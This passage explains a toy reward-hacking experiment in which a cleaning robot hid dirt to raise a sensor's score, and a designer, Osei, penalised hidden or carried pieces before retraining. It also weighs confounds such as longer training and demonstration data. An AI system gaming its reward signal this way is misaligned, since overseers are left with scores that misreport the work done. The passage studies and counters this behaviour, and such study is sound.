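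Osei then deducted 2 points for each piece of dirt that the robot hid or was still carrying at the end, which was more than the 1 point it gained by hiding a piece. The new robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same final sensor score as before. In this small world, the sensor's gain equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number hidden or still being carried, so the penalized pieces account for the whole gap between the sensor's gain and the number delivered.

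The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of cleaning without fooling the sensor. Both robots worked on a single fixed layout. The gap can be counted exactly only because the designer knew every way to fool the sensor, which is rarely true of a physical machine.
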